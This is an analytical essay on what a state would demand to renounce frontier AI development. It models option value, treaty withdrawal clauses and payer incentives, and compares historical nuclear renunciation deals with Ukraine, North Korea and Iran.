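State M could use the first kind of threat by promising to restart if a supplier cut off its access to frontier AI. The second kind would work less well for AI, because a war might end long before State M had trained a model. Doubt might be easier to create, since a finished model is a file and much easier to hide than plutonium, but that doubt could also provoke an attack on State M's data centres.

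### What would be left of an AI programme?

A country that can copy a 1945 bomb has a crude deterrent, even if other countries' bombs are now much better. With frontier AI, the level of capability a state would have to match keeps rising unless everyone stops.

| What State M keeps | If every state stops | If the leaders continue |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres for running models | Buildings and power supply stay useful for years | Soon too small, though the power supply is still valuable |
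| Chips | Lose value slowly as they wear out | Lose value quickly as the leaders buy more and better ones |
| Trained staff | Skills fade without practice | Skills fade faster, and foreign developers recruit the best people |
| Published methods | Keep their value | Become dated, but the leaders may publish new ones |
| Smaller models | Give engineers useful practice | Give them practice with increasingly outdated methods |

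The chips a state keeps could lose most of their value within a year or two. The power drawn by OpenAI's chips tripled in 2025. A state that matched OpenAI's computing power at the start of that year and then stopped buying chips would have had roughly a third as much as OpenAI by the end, or less if OpenAI's newer chips were more efficient.

How much of the option survives also depends on the treaty. Under the 2025 draft, some of the chips that State M kept for running models could later train new ones, but its engineers could practise only on the smaller training runs that the draft permits. Under the October 2026 proposal for chips that can't practically train models, State M would keep little more than its older chips, its buildings and their power supply.

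Knowledge is the hardest part of the option to remove. Ford (2024), in *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents*, points out that building nuclear weapons from scratch a second time would be far easier, because everyone now knows that it can be done and many people understand the basics. The same is true of frontier AI, although a state could lose some of the knowledge if the people who have it emigrate.

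For State M, each 0.1 increase in the chance of success is worth $8 billion, but each $10 billion cut in the cost of restarting is worth only $2 billion, because the state will probably never restart. A $10 billion stockpile of idle chips would therefore be a poor investment. Chips that pay for themselves by running existing models would preserve the same ability to restart, much as Japan's civilian nuclear industry preserves the country's ability to build nuclear weapons.

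To see how decay affects the price, assume that State M's chance of success falls by 0.01 a year if every state stops. If the leaders continue, assume that it falls by 0.05 a year and that the cost of restarting rises by $10 billion a year.

| Years until State M learns whether frontier AI is decisive | Option kept if every state stops | Option kept if the leaders continue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30 billion | $30 billion |
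| 2 | $28.4 billion | $18 billion |
| 5 | $26 billion | $0 |
| 10 | $22 billion | $0 |

For a State M that would otherwise have kept pace with the leaders, the price of renouncing after a five-year wait is $42 billion if every state stops and the full $68 billion if State M stops alone.

### The right to leave

Latent capability is worth little to State M if the state can't use it. Suppose that without a right to withdraw, there is a 50% chance that sanctions or a refusal to sell it chips would prevent a restart. State M then keeps only $15 billion of its option's value and needs $53 billion to sign. A reliable right to leave at once would lower the payment it needs to $38 billion.

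A notice period takes back a little of that saving. If State M loses $20 billion in benefits for each year's delay after frontier AI proves decisive, these are the effects of notice periods from Finke's July 2026 study:

| Notice period | Where it appears | Option kept | State M's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | New START, Biological Weapons Convention | $29.4 billion | $38.6 billion |
| 4 months | Finke's AI proposal | $29.2 billion | $38.8 billion |
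| 6 months | START | $28.8 billion | $39.2 billion |
| 12 months | Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | $27.6 billion | $40.4 billion |
| 2 years | Washington Naval Treaty | $25.2 billion | $42.8 billion |

State M loses this little by waiting only if it can still catch up. If an early lead is permanent, it could lose the whole option by waiting four months.

Finke also looked at the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the Paris climate agreement and the agreements that protect the ozone layer. None of the treaties he surveyed sets out conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mostly cover a single country that wants to leave early. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and has withdrawn from the Paris Agreement twice, but no country has left the Biological Weapons Convention.

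Several of the arms treaties let a country leave only if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. This wording can lead to disputes, and many countries still don't recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. State M should therefore ask for a clause under which proof that frontier AI is decisively important counts as an extraordinary event.

Finke chose a four-month notice period for withdrawal so that signatories could respond before an outsider finished building a frontier data centre, although the fastest planned gigawatt data centre will take twelve months to build. Four months is shorter than usual, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study by Koremenos and Nau.

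That reasoning works best for a country that can resume training as soon as the notice period ends. If State M had sold its chips and lost its engineers, it would still have to rebuild after those four months, while the outsider was already training.

If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw. He thinks the Washington Naval Treaty, which members could not leave for about fourteen years, was relatively successful, while withdrawals from other treaties have caused disputes. But removing the right would raise State M's price again, perhaps by more than the payer could afford.

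### What the payer loses

The payer also gets less for its money if State M can restart. Suppose the payer would offer up to $75 billion for a renunciation that State M could never reverse. State M wants $68 billion for that, so a deal is possible. If State M keeps its restart capacity, its price drops to $38 billion. But State M would build frontier AI only if it proved decisive, and in that case State M would still have a 0.6 chance of building it. The payer would get only 40% of the protection, which is worth $30 billion to it and is less than State M's price, so there is no deal.

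The payer's benefit falls by more than State M's price because State M subtracts the $90 billion cost of restarting from the value of what it keeps, while a successful restart hurts the payer just as much whatever it cost. In this example, the payer would do better to pay the extra for a permanent renunciation.

A renunciation that State M can reverse still makes sense if the payer mainly wants time. If delaying State M's programme were worth an extra $15 billion to the payer, perhaps because it gave safety researchers more time, the payer could offer up to $45 billion and both sides would gain. State M might also refuse any price unless it had some protection against domination by a country with frontier AI, and its ability to restart could provide part of that protection.

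The payer also has to watch what State M does as the treaty nears its end. Finke warns that AI developers could use the last years of a fixed-term agreement to prepare if they expect it to lapse. State M might then be closer to the frontier at the treaty's end than the payer would have estimated from its restart capacity at signing.

### Does the ability to restart make a treaty safer?

The idea that a state might keep some of the option after renouncing is as old as nuclear arms control. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed international control of atomic energy, with plants spread across many countries. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would have similar plants on theirs and could respond. Jonathan Schell's 1984 book *The Abolition* proposed that countries dismantle their nuclear weapons but keep the ability to rebuild them. Any country that rearmed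 and attacked would know that its victim could rearm too.

Keeping a reserve can also make governments willing to give up more. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament*, the United States dismantled thousands of warheads after the Cold War but kept a modest stockpile of retired ones in case relations deteriorated.

Kenneth Waltz thought Schell's kind of world would be unstable. In a crisis, each country would hurry to rearm in case another did so first and exploited its brief advantage. A country might also attack its rival's facilities before the rival could use them. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps counted eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which countries seriously considered attacking an adversary's nuclear plants to stop it from getting a bomb. Ford thinks latency can deter aggression in some cases, but he doubts that Schell's arrangement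 would last.

For AI, the incentive to cheat depends largely on how long each country takes to restart and how soon others notice. Suppose State M and State N both need a year, and inspectors discover State N's secret restart after three months. If State M restarts immediately, it can finish three months behind, which may be close enough to make cheating pointless. If State M has given up so much that it needs three years, State N gets a 27-month lead. Removing only one side's latent capability can therefore make cheating more attractive to the other.

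The United States and China would find it hard to arrange equal restart times. The United States has about five times as much AI computing capacity, so if both countries kept their data centres, it could probably restart faster. China would have good reason to demand either more chips or deeper American cuts before signing.

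## Would anyone pay the price, and keep paying?

State M's price matters only if somebody would pay it. Take the State M with a 0.25 chance of reaching the frontier, whose right to build is worth $8 billion. If its attempt would expose the payer to an expected harm of $20 billion, any payment between $8 billion and $20 billion leaves both better off. (These figures, and the other State M figures below, are illustrative.)

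A payer may have good reason to compensate a state that would probably fail to build frontier AI, because even a failed attempt can do harm. State M's engineers might release something dangerous along the way, or thieves might steal a half-finished model. The payer might also hurt itself by reacting badly to the attempt. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model states that can put resources into either safety or speed, and note that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into speed.

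Suppose an attempt costs the payer $60 billion whether or not it succeeds, and another $160 billion if it does. State M would try only if frontier AI proved decisive, which has a probability of 0.2.

| State M's chance of success (q) | Least State M would accept | Most the payer would give |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0 | $0, since State M wouldn't try |
| 0.16 | $0.8 billion | $17.1 billion |
| 0.25 | $8 billion | $20 billion |
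| 0.4 | $20 billion | $24.8 billion |
| 1 | $68 billion | $44 billion |

The payer gets the best value from states that would find it barely worthwhile to try to build frontier AI. Once q passes 0.5, State M wants more than its restraint is worth to the payer.

The payer might be overestimating the harm, though. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that isn't very capable uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. If State M did harm only when it succeeded, the payer's limit at a q of 0.25 would fall from $20 billion to $11 billion.

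### Waiting for somebody else to pay

The harm would probably fall on several countries. If five countries each stood to lose $4 billion, none of them would pay State M's $8 billion price alone. If they split it equally, each would pay $1.6 billion and be $2.4 billion better off. But a country that stayed out while the other four paid would avoid the $4 billion loss without paying anything, so each has a reason to wait for the others to pay.

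The five could make their pledges conditional, so that no money is due unless everyone contributes. That helps only if they would let the deal collapse when one country refuses. The other four would still gain by paying $2 billion each, and the country that refuses may be counting on them to pay.

If one country bears most of the harm, it may have to pay for everyone. With $12 billion at stake, it would gain $4 billion by paying State M's whole price, while the others would be protected for free. The United States might well be in this position, and it would have good reason to complain.

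### Why the payments might stop

A payer that willingly signs an agreement may later want to stop paying. The political scientist James Fearon has analysed *commitment problems*, in which states can't reach a bargain that would benefit both because one of them will have a reason to break it later. Shifts in power often cause these problems. Once the leader in AI is far enough ahead, the laggard can no longer threaten to catch up, so the leader has no reason to keep paying.

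Suppose State M's q starts at 0.25 and falls by 0.02 each year it stays out of the race. Its right to build then loses $1.6 billion in value a year and is worthless after five years. The payer promises to pay $1.6 billion at the end of each year.

At the end of year five, State M wouldn't try to build anyway, so the payer can withhold the last instalment. State M can foresee this, so it will resume at the end of year four, while its right is still worth $1.6 billion. But if State M will resume then regardless, the payer has no reason to pay for year four either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the deal never starts.

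Paying in advance puts the risk on the payer instead. State M could take the payment for year five and resume frontier AI development the same day. It would be most tempted to do this if it received a single large payment at the start.

Smaller instalments help. With monthly payments, about $130 million would be at stake in the last month, and the embarrassment of breaking a treaty might outweigh that.

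A payer can also stop for domestic reasons. The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) argued that the United States must make sure countries that restrain their nuclear programmes actually receive the benefits. It wanted Congress and the executive branch to consult more closely, so that later sanctions wouldn't violate a deal the president had made.

### Paying in knowledge

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes a deal in which the leader shares some of its older technology and the laggard stays out of the race but can still threaten to enter it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency because the Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offered civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up the bomb. Stafford and Trager marked the paper as preliminary, and GovAI's *International institutions and agreements* page lists it as a journal article without naming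 a journal, so it may not have been peer reviewed.

Their model has a leader and a laggard, separated by a gap of one or more discoveries. Both want to be first to *transformative AI*, a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation, but neither knows how many discoveries it will take. With the numbers from their main example, each period goes like this:

1. Each side decides whether to do research, which costs it 1 unit.
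2. Research has a 0.4 chance of producing a discovery. It can also cause a failure that hurts both sides, at an expected cost of 0.25 to each.
3. If a discovery extends the most advanced knowledge, there is a 0.1 chance that it is transformative AI. If it is, neither side has any further moves.
4. Otherwise, whichever side is ahead can share as much of its extra knowledge as it likes. Shared knowledge causes no new failures, because the leader has already tested it.

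Each ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 a period forever. A side that has it alone gets the whole 0.9, and if both have it they split the benefit. The winner of the race to transformative AI gets 1 a period from then on, and the loser loses 4. Both sides value a unit next period at 0.95 of a unit now.

Under the deal, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it shares one older discovery with the laggard, so the gap stays the same. It doesn't share the final discovery. If the leader withholds a discovery it owes, or the laggard does any research, cooperation ends for good and the two go back to racing, a kind of punishment game theorists call a *grim trigger*.

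Stafford and Trager plot which side would break the deal at each gap. The payoffs below follow from their rules and numbers but leave out what each side earns from its existing knowledge. The leader's payoffs apply when it has just made a discovery and must decide whether to share it.

| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard keeps the deal | Laggard races | Leader shares | Leader withholds | Result |
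|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −2.4 | 1.7 | 43.9 | 40.8 | Laggard defects |
| 2 | 24% | −2.4 | −4.7 | 43.9 | 43.1 | Deal holds |
| 3 | 17% | −2.4 | −8.2 | 43.9 | 44.4 | Leader defects |

At a gap of one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give it up. At three or more, the laggard would gladly accept the deal, but the leader is no longer worried enough to share. The deal works only at a gap of two, and even then the leader prefers sharing by less than 2%, so a small change in the numbers could break the deal.

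A less important prize can make agreement harder. In the second example, the loser of the race loses 1 a period instead of 4. At a gap of one, the laggard would now accept the deal, because it gets 23.5 from cooperating and 21.0 from racing. But the leader has less to fear from a race, so it gets 45.0 from withholding and still only 43.9 from sharing. Wider gaps make withholding even more attractive, so there is no gap at which both would agree.

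The outcome also depends on the size of AI's everyday benefits. If they are small enough, a laggard far behind drops out without being paid. If they are very large, both sides want to race whatever the gap. If they are moderate, a deal may require a moderate gap, as in the first example. In a related result, Yotov and colleagues (2025) model countries that divide their resources between arms and ordinary production, and find that technology leaders are more likely to block transfers to laggards when the initial gap is larger.

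A deal to share technology can work without perfect inspections. Stafford and Trager consider a laggard that does secret research while still receiving the leader's technology. The laggard has to pay for the research and risks a failure that would expose it. If transformative AI is far off or failures are harmful enough, cheating isn't worth it. In another version, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one on a fixed schedule instead. This can also work, but the deal may collapse if bad luck leaves the leader with no discoveries left to share.

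A real agreement would need a way to measure knowledge. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date. For State M, the date would have to be recent, because open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Much of what a leader would think safe to share is therefore already available for free. The leader might have to share training methods or the models it keeps for its own military, which it would be much more reluctant to share.

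### When cash works better

Stafford and Trager also let the leader pay the laggard in cash. They find cases where both cash and sharing work, and cases where only one does.

If the leader pays in cash, the gap grows with each discovery it makes. If a laggard that is far enough behind would drop out anyway, the leader will eventually stop paying, and the deal can unravel as State M's yearly instalments did. The deal unravels when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is a long way off. If discoveries are rare, even a leader that would stop after one more discovery may keep paying for a long time, so the laggard has less reason to quit early. Sharing avoids this because the laggard never falls further behind.

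Cash can succeed in their second example, where sharing fails at every gap. Suppose the leader pays 3 units at the end of each period in which the laggard has done no research, and any breach starts a permanent race. Neither side then gains by breaking the deal, however wide the gap becomes. Without the payments, the laggard would do research however far behind it was, because its ordinary discoveries are worth more than they cost. The leader is therefore always paying to prevent research that would otherwise happen.

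Under the sharing deal, the leader gives up an average of 3.1 units a period, about the same as it would by paying cash. But it loses nearly 8.6 units at once whenever it shares a discovery, which is when it is most tempted to cheat, whereas it would pay cash in smaller amounts.

### What the nuclear models add

In Stafford and Trager's model, the players cannot attack each other. Models of nuclear bargaining usually allow attacks, and their conclusions about when a payer should pay differ from Stafford and Trager's.

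*The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel, 2019) models bargaining between a state that could build nuclear weapons and its rival. If the rival could credibly threaten a preventive war, or if building would cost too much, the state doesn't build and gets nothing for its restraint. Otherwise, the rival immediately offers concessions that match the value of the programme, and the state accepts. *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (Duck of Minerva, 2012) notes that the rival has to make these concessions in every period.

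Suppose a frontier programme would let State M win concessions worth $5 billion a year from the payer, but cost State M the equivalent of $3 billion a year. State M would accept $2 billion a year to stay out. If the payer stopped, State M would build and the payer would lose $5 billion a year, so the payer keeps paying. The $3 billion a year that State M saves by not building is the surplus that makes a deal worthwhile for both.

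This depends on State M still being able to build frontier AI. In *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (Spaniel 2016), a deal can fail if the state expects to lose its ability to build, because the rival will break its promise once that ability is gone. Frontier AI seems more exposed to this problem than nuclear weapons, because the ability to build it fades faster.

Spaniel also finds that a state can sometimes gain when building the bomb becomes more expensive. Duck of Minerva explains that if the bomb were too cheap, the rival would give up on concessions and might attack instead. Export controls on chips could help State M in a similar way, provided they didn't make building frontier AI so expensive that nobody needed to pay State M to refrain.

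Bas and Coe, in *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), think timing matters more. They expect deals either early, when a nuclear programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success, but rarely in between. A deal is possible only if there would otherwise be a costly conflict. The payer can enforce an early deal with sanctions. A late deal must be more generous, and enforcing it requires the threat of immediate conflict. Bas and Coe report that the historical record of nuclear deals supports these predictions.

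A state may turn down an early deal if it expects a more generous one later. Suppose State M's q is now 0.16, which makes its right to build worth $0.8 billion. By spending $2 billion, it could get a one-in-four chance of raising q to 0.4, at which point the payer would offer at least $20 billion. Carrying on is worth 0.25 × 20 − 2, or $3 billion, so State M should refuse anything less. The payer could promise never to make the later offer, but State M wouldn't believe it, because once q reached 0.4 the payer would be better off paying than facing the attempt.

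The payer may also learn too late how far State M's AI programme has progressed. In an earlier model, Bas and Coe describe a state that can't clearly see its rival's nuclear progress and waits to attack until success seems imminent. The state sometimes attacks by mistake or is surprised when its rival gets the bomb. An AI programme would be at least as hard to judge, so a payer has good reason to buy State M out early, even at several times the $0.8 billion.

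In *Explaining peace during long and rapid power shifts*, Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel (2025) consider what happens when conventional military power grows gradually. After making a series of small concessions, the declining state may offer a "grand bargain", backed by a threat of war, to stop the shift in power. They think the end of the British-Russian rivalry in Central Asia fits this pattern. Frontier AI may fit it too, since capability also grows step by step, but the threat would have to be believable. A great power might threaten State M's data centres but would hesitate to attack those of a nuclear-armed rival.

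### More players, different beliefs and a longer game

Stafford and Trager's model has only two players. With a second leader, State M could get technology from China if the United States stopped sharing, so the threat of a cut-off would do less to keep State M out of the race. China has already promised AI help to developing countries without any reported demand that they renounce anything. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids this problem by putting the United States and China in the same coalition, though they would have to agree on who pays.

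A payer may also face many laggards. Buying out one State M for $8 billion looks sensible, but buying out ten would cost $80 billion. If three of the ten refused and built frontier AI, much of the harm the payer wanted to avoid would still happen, so it would be willing to pay the other seven less.

State M may not be in the same race as the United States and China. oiip's *The Great AI Game* argues that AI is a winner-takes-all contest for those two, but that other countries can get strategically sufficient capabilities without building frontier models. If so, State M's position looks like the low-stakes example, in which the laggard would happily give up and the leader won't share. Cash would be the more promising payment, if the leader thought State M's attempt was worth preventing.

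The model also assumes that both sides know the gap and agree on the odds. In reality, State M's ministers may think q is 0.4 when it is 0.25. They would then ask for at least $20 billion, which is the payer's limit. In Spaniel's nuclear model, a rival that is unsure about the other state's programme may prefer a low offer that carries some risk of refusal. Suppose there is a 70% chance that State M's price is $8 billion and a 30% chance that it is $18 billion. A payer with a limit of $20 billion expects to gain $8.4 billion by offering $8 billion and only $2 billion by offering $18 billion, so it should make the low offer and accept a 30% chance that State M builds. State M would therefore like the payer to believe its price is $18 billion.

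Finally, the model ends when one side reaches transformative AI, which amounts to assuming that the winner's advantage is permanent and the loser can't respond. If the loser could catch up within months, it would lose less by coming second, and its threat to build would still give the leader a reason to keep paying. If the first breakthrough is final, State M can't count on anything due after it, including a share of the leader's gains, so it should insist on being compensated before then.

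## What were states paid to give up nuclear weapons programmes?

No government has yet been paid to renounce frontier AI, but several have given up nuclear weapons or the means of making them. Most received very little from others in return. The table gives rough values in 2026 dollars, adjusted for US consumer price inflation. The GDP shares use World Bank figures, except for North Korea's, which uses an estimate by South Korea's central bank.

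| State | What it gave up | What it was promised | What it received | Approximate value (2026 dollars; share of GDP at the time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 1994 | About 4,400 inherited warheads, with missiles and bombers | Reactor fuel, debt relief, dismantling aid | Nearly everything | $3.8–5.2 billion; 3–4.5% |
| Kazakhstan, 1992–95 | 104 inherited missiles, some 40 bombers, and uranium for bombs | Payment for uranium, dismantling aid | About $25 million for 600 kg of uranium, plus dismantling aid | $55 million for the uranium; 0.1% |
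| North Korea, 1994 | Plutonium production, frozen but not dismantled | Two reactors costing $4.6 billion, and fuel oil | Oil, often late, and no reactors | $10 billion promised for the reactors; about 22% |
| Libya, 2003 | Centrifuge parts, a bomb design, chemical weapons | Better relations and an end to sanctions | Sanctions relief, including $1.3 billion of its own frozen assets | $2.3 billion; 4–5% |
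| Iran, 2015 | Most of its centrifuges and enriched uranium | Sanctions relief, including about $50 billion of its own usable funds | Partial relief until 2018 | $70 billion; 12% |
| South Korea, 1975–76 | A planned French plutonium plant and weapons research | Continued alliance and help with civilian reactors | Both | No separate payment |
| South Africa, 1989–91 | Six bombs it had built itself | Nothing | Nothing | Zero |

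Libya and Iran mostly got their own money back. Libya also paid $2.7 billion to the families of people killed in the Lockerbie bombing as a condition of getting sanctions lifted.

| State | Other terms | Pressure | Did the deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Security assurances, closer ties with the West | Diplomatic isolation, loss of aid | Ukraine kept its side; Russia invaded in 2014 and 2022 |
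| Kazakhstan | Similar assurances | Mild | Yes |
| North Korea | Steps towards normal relations | Sanctions and a risk of war | Collapsed in 2002–03 |
| Libya | Diplomatic recognition | Sanctions, and the invasion of Iraq that year | Libya largely complied; NATO helped rebels overthrow its government in 2011 |
| Iran | Limited enrichment allowed | Sanctions and threats of attack | The United States left in 2018 and Iran later exceeded the limits |
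| South Korea | American protection | A threat to review the whole alliance | Yes, apart from small undeclared experiments |
| South Africa | An easier return to international life | Sanctions, mainly over apartheid | Yes |

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. Its security had improved as Cuban troops left Angola and the Cold War ended, and its white government was preparing to hand over power. By then it probably saw the bombs as a liability.

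### Ukraine: paid for the uranium

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011) counts 176 intercontinental missiles, 44 bombers, about 1,900 strategic warheads and about 2,500 tactical ones. Pifer, a former American ambassador to Ukraine, writes that Ukraine could use little of this arsenal.

Russia and Ukraine both said that launching a missile required orders from both presidents. In late 1993, American officials learned that only Ukrainian troops were guarding the stored warheads, though Russia had removed their firing devices. The Americans thought Ukraine might be able to gain sole control of the missiles. Ukraine therefore had something like an option to acquire a nuclear deterrent, though exercising it would have cost a lot.

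Soon after independence, senior rocket officers explained the difficulties of keeping nuclear weapons to Ukrainian officials. The warheads would last no more than 10–15 years, and Ukraine had nowhere to test replacements. It would also need a supply of tritium, a gas that boosts the explosion and decays over time. Pifer estimates that the necessary infrastructure would have cost billions of dollars, if not tens of billions. Ukraine's whole economy produced about $52 billion in 1994.

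Ukraine had sent its tactical warheads to Russia by May 1992 without agreeing on a price. It bargained harder over the rest, and in September 1993 it reached a deal with Russia at Massandra in Crimea. The deal collapsed almost at once amid complaints in Kyiv that the president had given up too much. The United States then joined the negotiations, and the three countries' presidents signed an agreement in Moscow on 14 January 1994.

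Under the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994), Russia would send Ukraine reactor fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium within ten months, and Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads in the same period. The remaining warheads and fuel would follow. The United States promised Ukraine at least $175 million for dismantling, and advanced Russia $60 million from a separate uranium purchase to start making the fuel.

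The documents give no dollar value for the fuel, but the separate uranium purchase allows a rough estimate. Russia expected about $12 billion for 500 tons of bomb-grade uranium, the equivalent of around 20,000 warheads, or $600,000 a warhead. At that rate, the uranium in Ukraine's strategic warheads was worth about $1.1 billion before processing costs.

| What Ukraine got | Approximate value in 1994 | What it was for |
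|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel from Russia | $1.1 billion | Uranium in the strategic warheads |
| Debt relief from Russia | $400–520 million | Uranium in the tactical warheads |
| American dismantling aid | At least $175 million | Destroying missiles, silos and bombers |
| The rest of a planned $700 million American programme | Up to $525 million | Mostly economic and political reform |

The total is $1.7–2.4 billion, depending on how much of the last row we count. That is roughly half a million dollars a warhead. The debt relief was probably worth less than its face value because, as an American negotiator had pointed out, Russia had little prospect of collecting the money.

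Almost none of this money paid Ukraine for giving up a deterrent. Russia paid for the uranium, and the American money covered dismantling costs that Ukraine would otherwise have paid itself. In return for the deterrent, Ukraine got security assurances and better relations with the West. It also avoided the cost of keeping the weapons, which may have been larger than the whole package.

Washington and Moscow also worried about what other countries would ask for. Russia would promise the debt relief only in a private letter, because it feared similar demands from other former Soviet republics. James Baker, the American secretary of state until 1992, had at first resisted security assurances for the same reason. A payer dealing with several State Ms could also try to keep its offers secret, but they probably wouldn't stay secret for long.

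The exchange itself went well. Trains took the warheads to Russia in batches and Russia sent fuel back, so neither side had to trust the other with much at any one time. Ukrainian experts could watch the warheads being dismantled. The last warheads had left Ukraine by 1 June 1996.

### What the assurances were worth

The security assurances signed in Budapest in December 1994 required little of the countries that gave them. Baker had agreed to the idea only because it repeated existing American commitments. His successors kept the document legally non-binding so that it wouldn't need Senate approval. The Americans also insisted on the word "assurance" instead of "guarantee". Ukrainian and Russian use the same word for both, so an American official read the distinction into the negotiating record.

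Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to attack it. The promise of help was much narrower, committing the signatories to seek action by the UN Security Council if Ukraine faced aggression involving nuclear weapons. Russia can veto Security Council action, and its later invasions used conventional forces. Yet many people in Ukraine understood the memorandum as a guarantee, and Kyiv Post's *Text of 1994 Budapest Memorandum* uses that word to introduce it.

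Judgements of the price have changed with events. In 2011, Pifer called the process a diplomatic success and recalled that few people in the 1990s had expected a major war with Russia. In early 2014, Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes* noted that Kyiv had never invoked the memorandum. Weeks later, Russia seized Crimea and refused to join the consultations Ukraine requested.

In 1993 the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent because no other country would protect it from Russia. Days before Russia's full invasion in 2022, President Volodymyr Zelensky complained that Ukraine had neither nuclear weapons nor security. Bill Clinton said in 2023 that he regretted his part in persuading Ukraine to give up the weapons.

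Keeping the weapons would have been worth more than the package if it had made the war about three or four percentage points less likely, ignoring the cost of keeping them. In February 2025, the World Bank and its partners put the cost of rebuilding Ukraine at $524 billion over ten years. Discounted from 2022 to 1994 at 5% a year after inflation, compounded annually, that comes to about $134 billion in today's dollars, compared with $3.8–5.2 billion for the package. Counting the people killed would make the required reduction in the chance of war much smaller.

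The calculation shows that the cash was a minor part of the price, since a slightly more reliable promise of protection would have been worth more than all the fuel and debt relief. It doesn't prove that Ukraine made a mistake. If Ukraine had kept the weapons, Russia might have attacked sooner, and the West might have cut Ukraine off in the 1990s, when its economy was collapsing.

### North Korea: two reactors that never ran

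North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, after inspectors questioned how much plutonium it had made. By spring 1994 the dispute threatened to become a war. In October, the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework.

North Korea froze a small working reactor, two larger ones under construction and a plant for extracting plutonium. It could put off dismantling them for at least five years (Congressional Research Service, 2001). American intelligence concluded that North Korea had probably already made at least one weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2002). So the payers bought a halt to plutonium production and left disarmament for later.

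In return, the United States promised two light-water reactors, whose plutonium is harder to use in bombs, according to NTI's *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)*. NTI puts their planned capacity at about 2,000 megawatts and their target date at 2003. Until they were ready, North Korea would get 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year to replace the power its own reactors would have produced.

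The United States would not pay the full $4.6 billion, so it set up a consortium, KEDO, with South Korea and Japan. Aoki (2017), in *KEDO*, reports that South Korea offered to pay 70% and Japan about $1 billion, which left a gap of around $400 million. The European Union later contributed $15 million a year for five years in exchange for a seat on the board. Russia also wanted a seat but wouldn't provide significant funds. China supported the deal but said it could help more from outside the consortium.

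North Korea was supposed to repay the reactors' $4.6 billion cost over twenty years, without interest, once they were finished. At a 5% annual discount rate, twenty equal yearly repayments would have been worth about $2.9 billion on the day the reactors were completed, leaving a subsidy of about $1.7 billion. Some KEDO members doubted that North Korea would ever repay, in which case the whole $4.6 billion would have been a gift.

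The reactors might also have been worth much less to North Korea than they cost. Aoki notes that the country's electricity grid couldn't have handled even one. Upgrading it would have cost more than $1 billion, and no KEDO member wanted to pay. An AI equivalent would be giving State M a data centre without the power to run it.

The project was soon late:

- **1995:** Secretary of State Warren Christopher told Congress that the American share would be $20–30 million a year, far too little. Republicans who disliked the agreement had just won both houses, and oil shipments often arrived late.
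- **1998:** North Korea tested a long-range missile. Congress cut the $35 million oil budget and Japan suspended its reactor money, though both later relented.
- **1999:** KEDO signed the main construction contract, five years after the Agreed Framework.
- **2002:** Builders poured the first concrete in August. Weeks later, Washington accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb. In November KEDO suspended the oil, starting with the December shipment.
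- **2003:** North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and restarted its reactor.
- **2006:** KEDO cancelled the project in May, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October.

By then the consortium had spent $1.56 billion on the reactors, of which South Korea had paid $1.13 billion. *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin and Nikitin, 2014) puts American aid from 1995 to 2008 at over $1.3 billion, about 40% of it for energy. Some of the energy aid came under a later agreement, after the Framework had collapsed.

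The two sides still disagreed about who owed whom. North Korea kept $44.5 million of equipment and facilities, and in 2011 it demanded $5.7 billion in compensation, according to The Korea Times' *NK demands $5.7 bil. over failed energy project* (2011). South Korean taxpayers have paid an average of 74.2 billion won a year in interest on the project's debts over twelve years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Nuclear Development Halts "Inter-Korean Light Water Reactor" Project*.

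The payers got a long delay, though not the disarmament they had been promised. The freeze at the plutonium plants held for eight years and cost them very roughly $250 million a year. North Korea never finished the two larger reactors, which could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year.

Each side blamed the other for the collapse of the 1994 Agreed Framework. North Korea cheated by pursuing enrichment, while the consortium was years late with the reactors. Paying in a few large items made these problems worse, because North Korea would have got nothing from the reactors until the end. Ukraine, by contrast, received fuel as each batch of warheads left.

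### Iran: the price after a war

The 2015 agreement capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67%, enough for power stations but far below the level needed for weapons, and cut its uranium stockpile to 300 kilograms. International inspectors reported that Iran was complying when President Trump withdrew in 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran later enriched uranium to 60%, most of the way to weapons grade.

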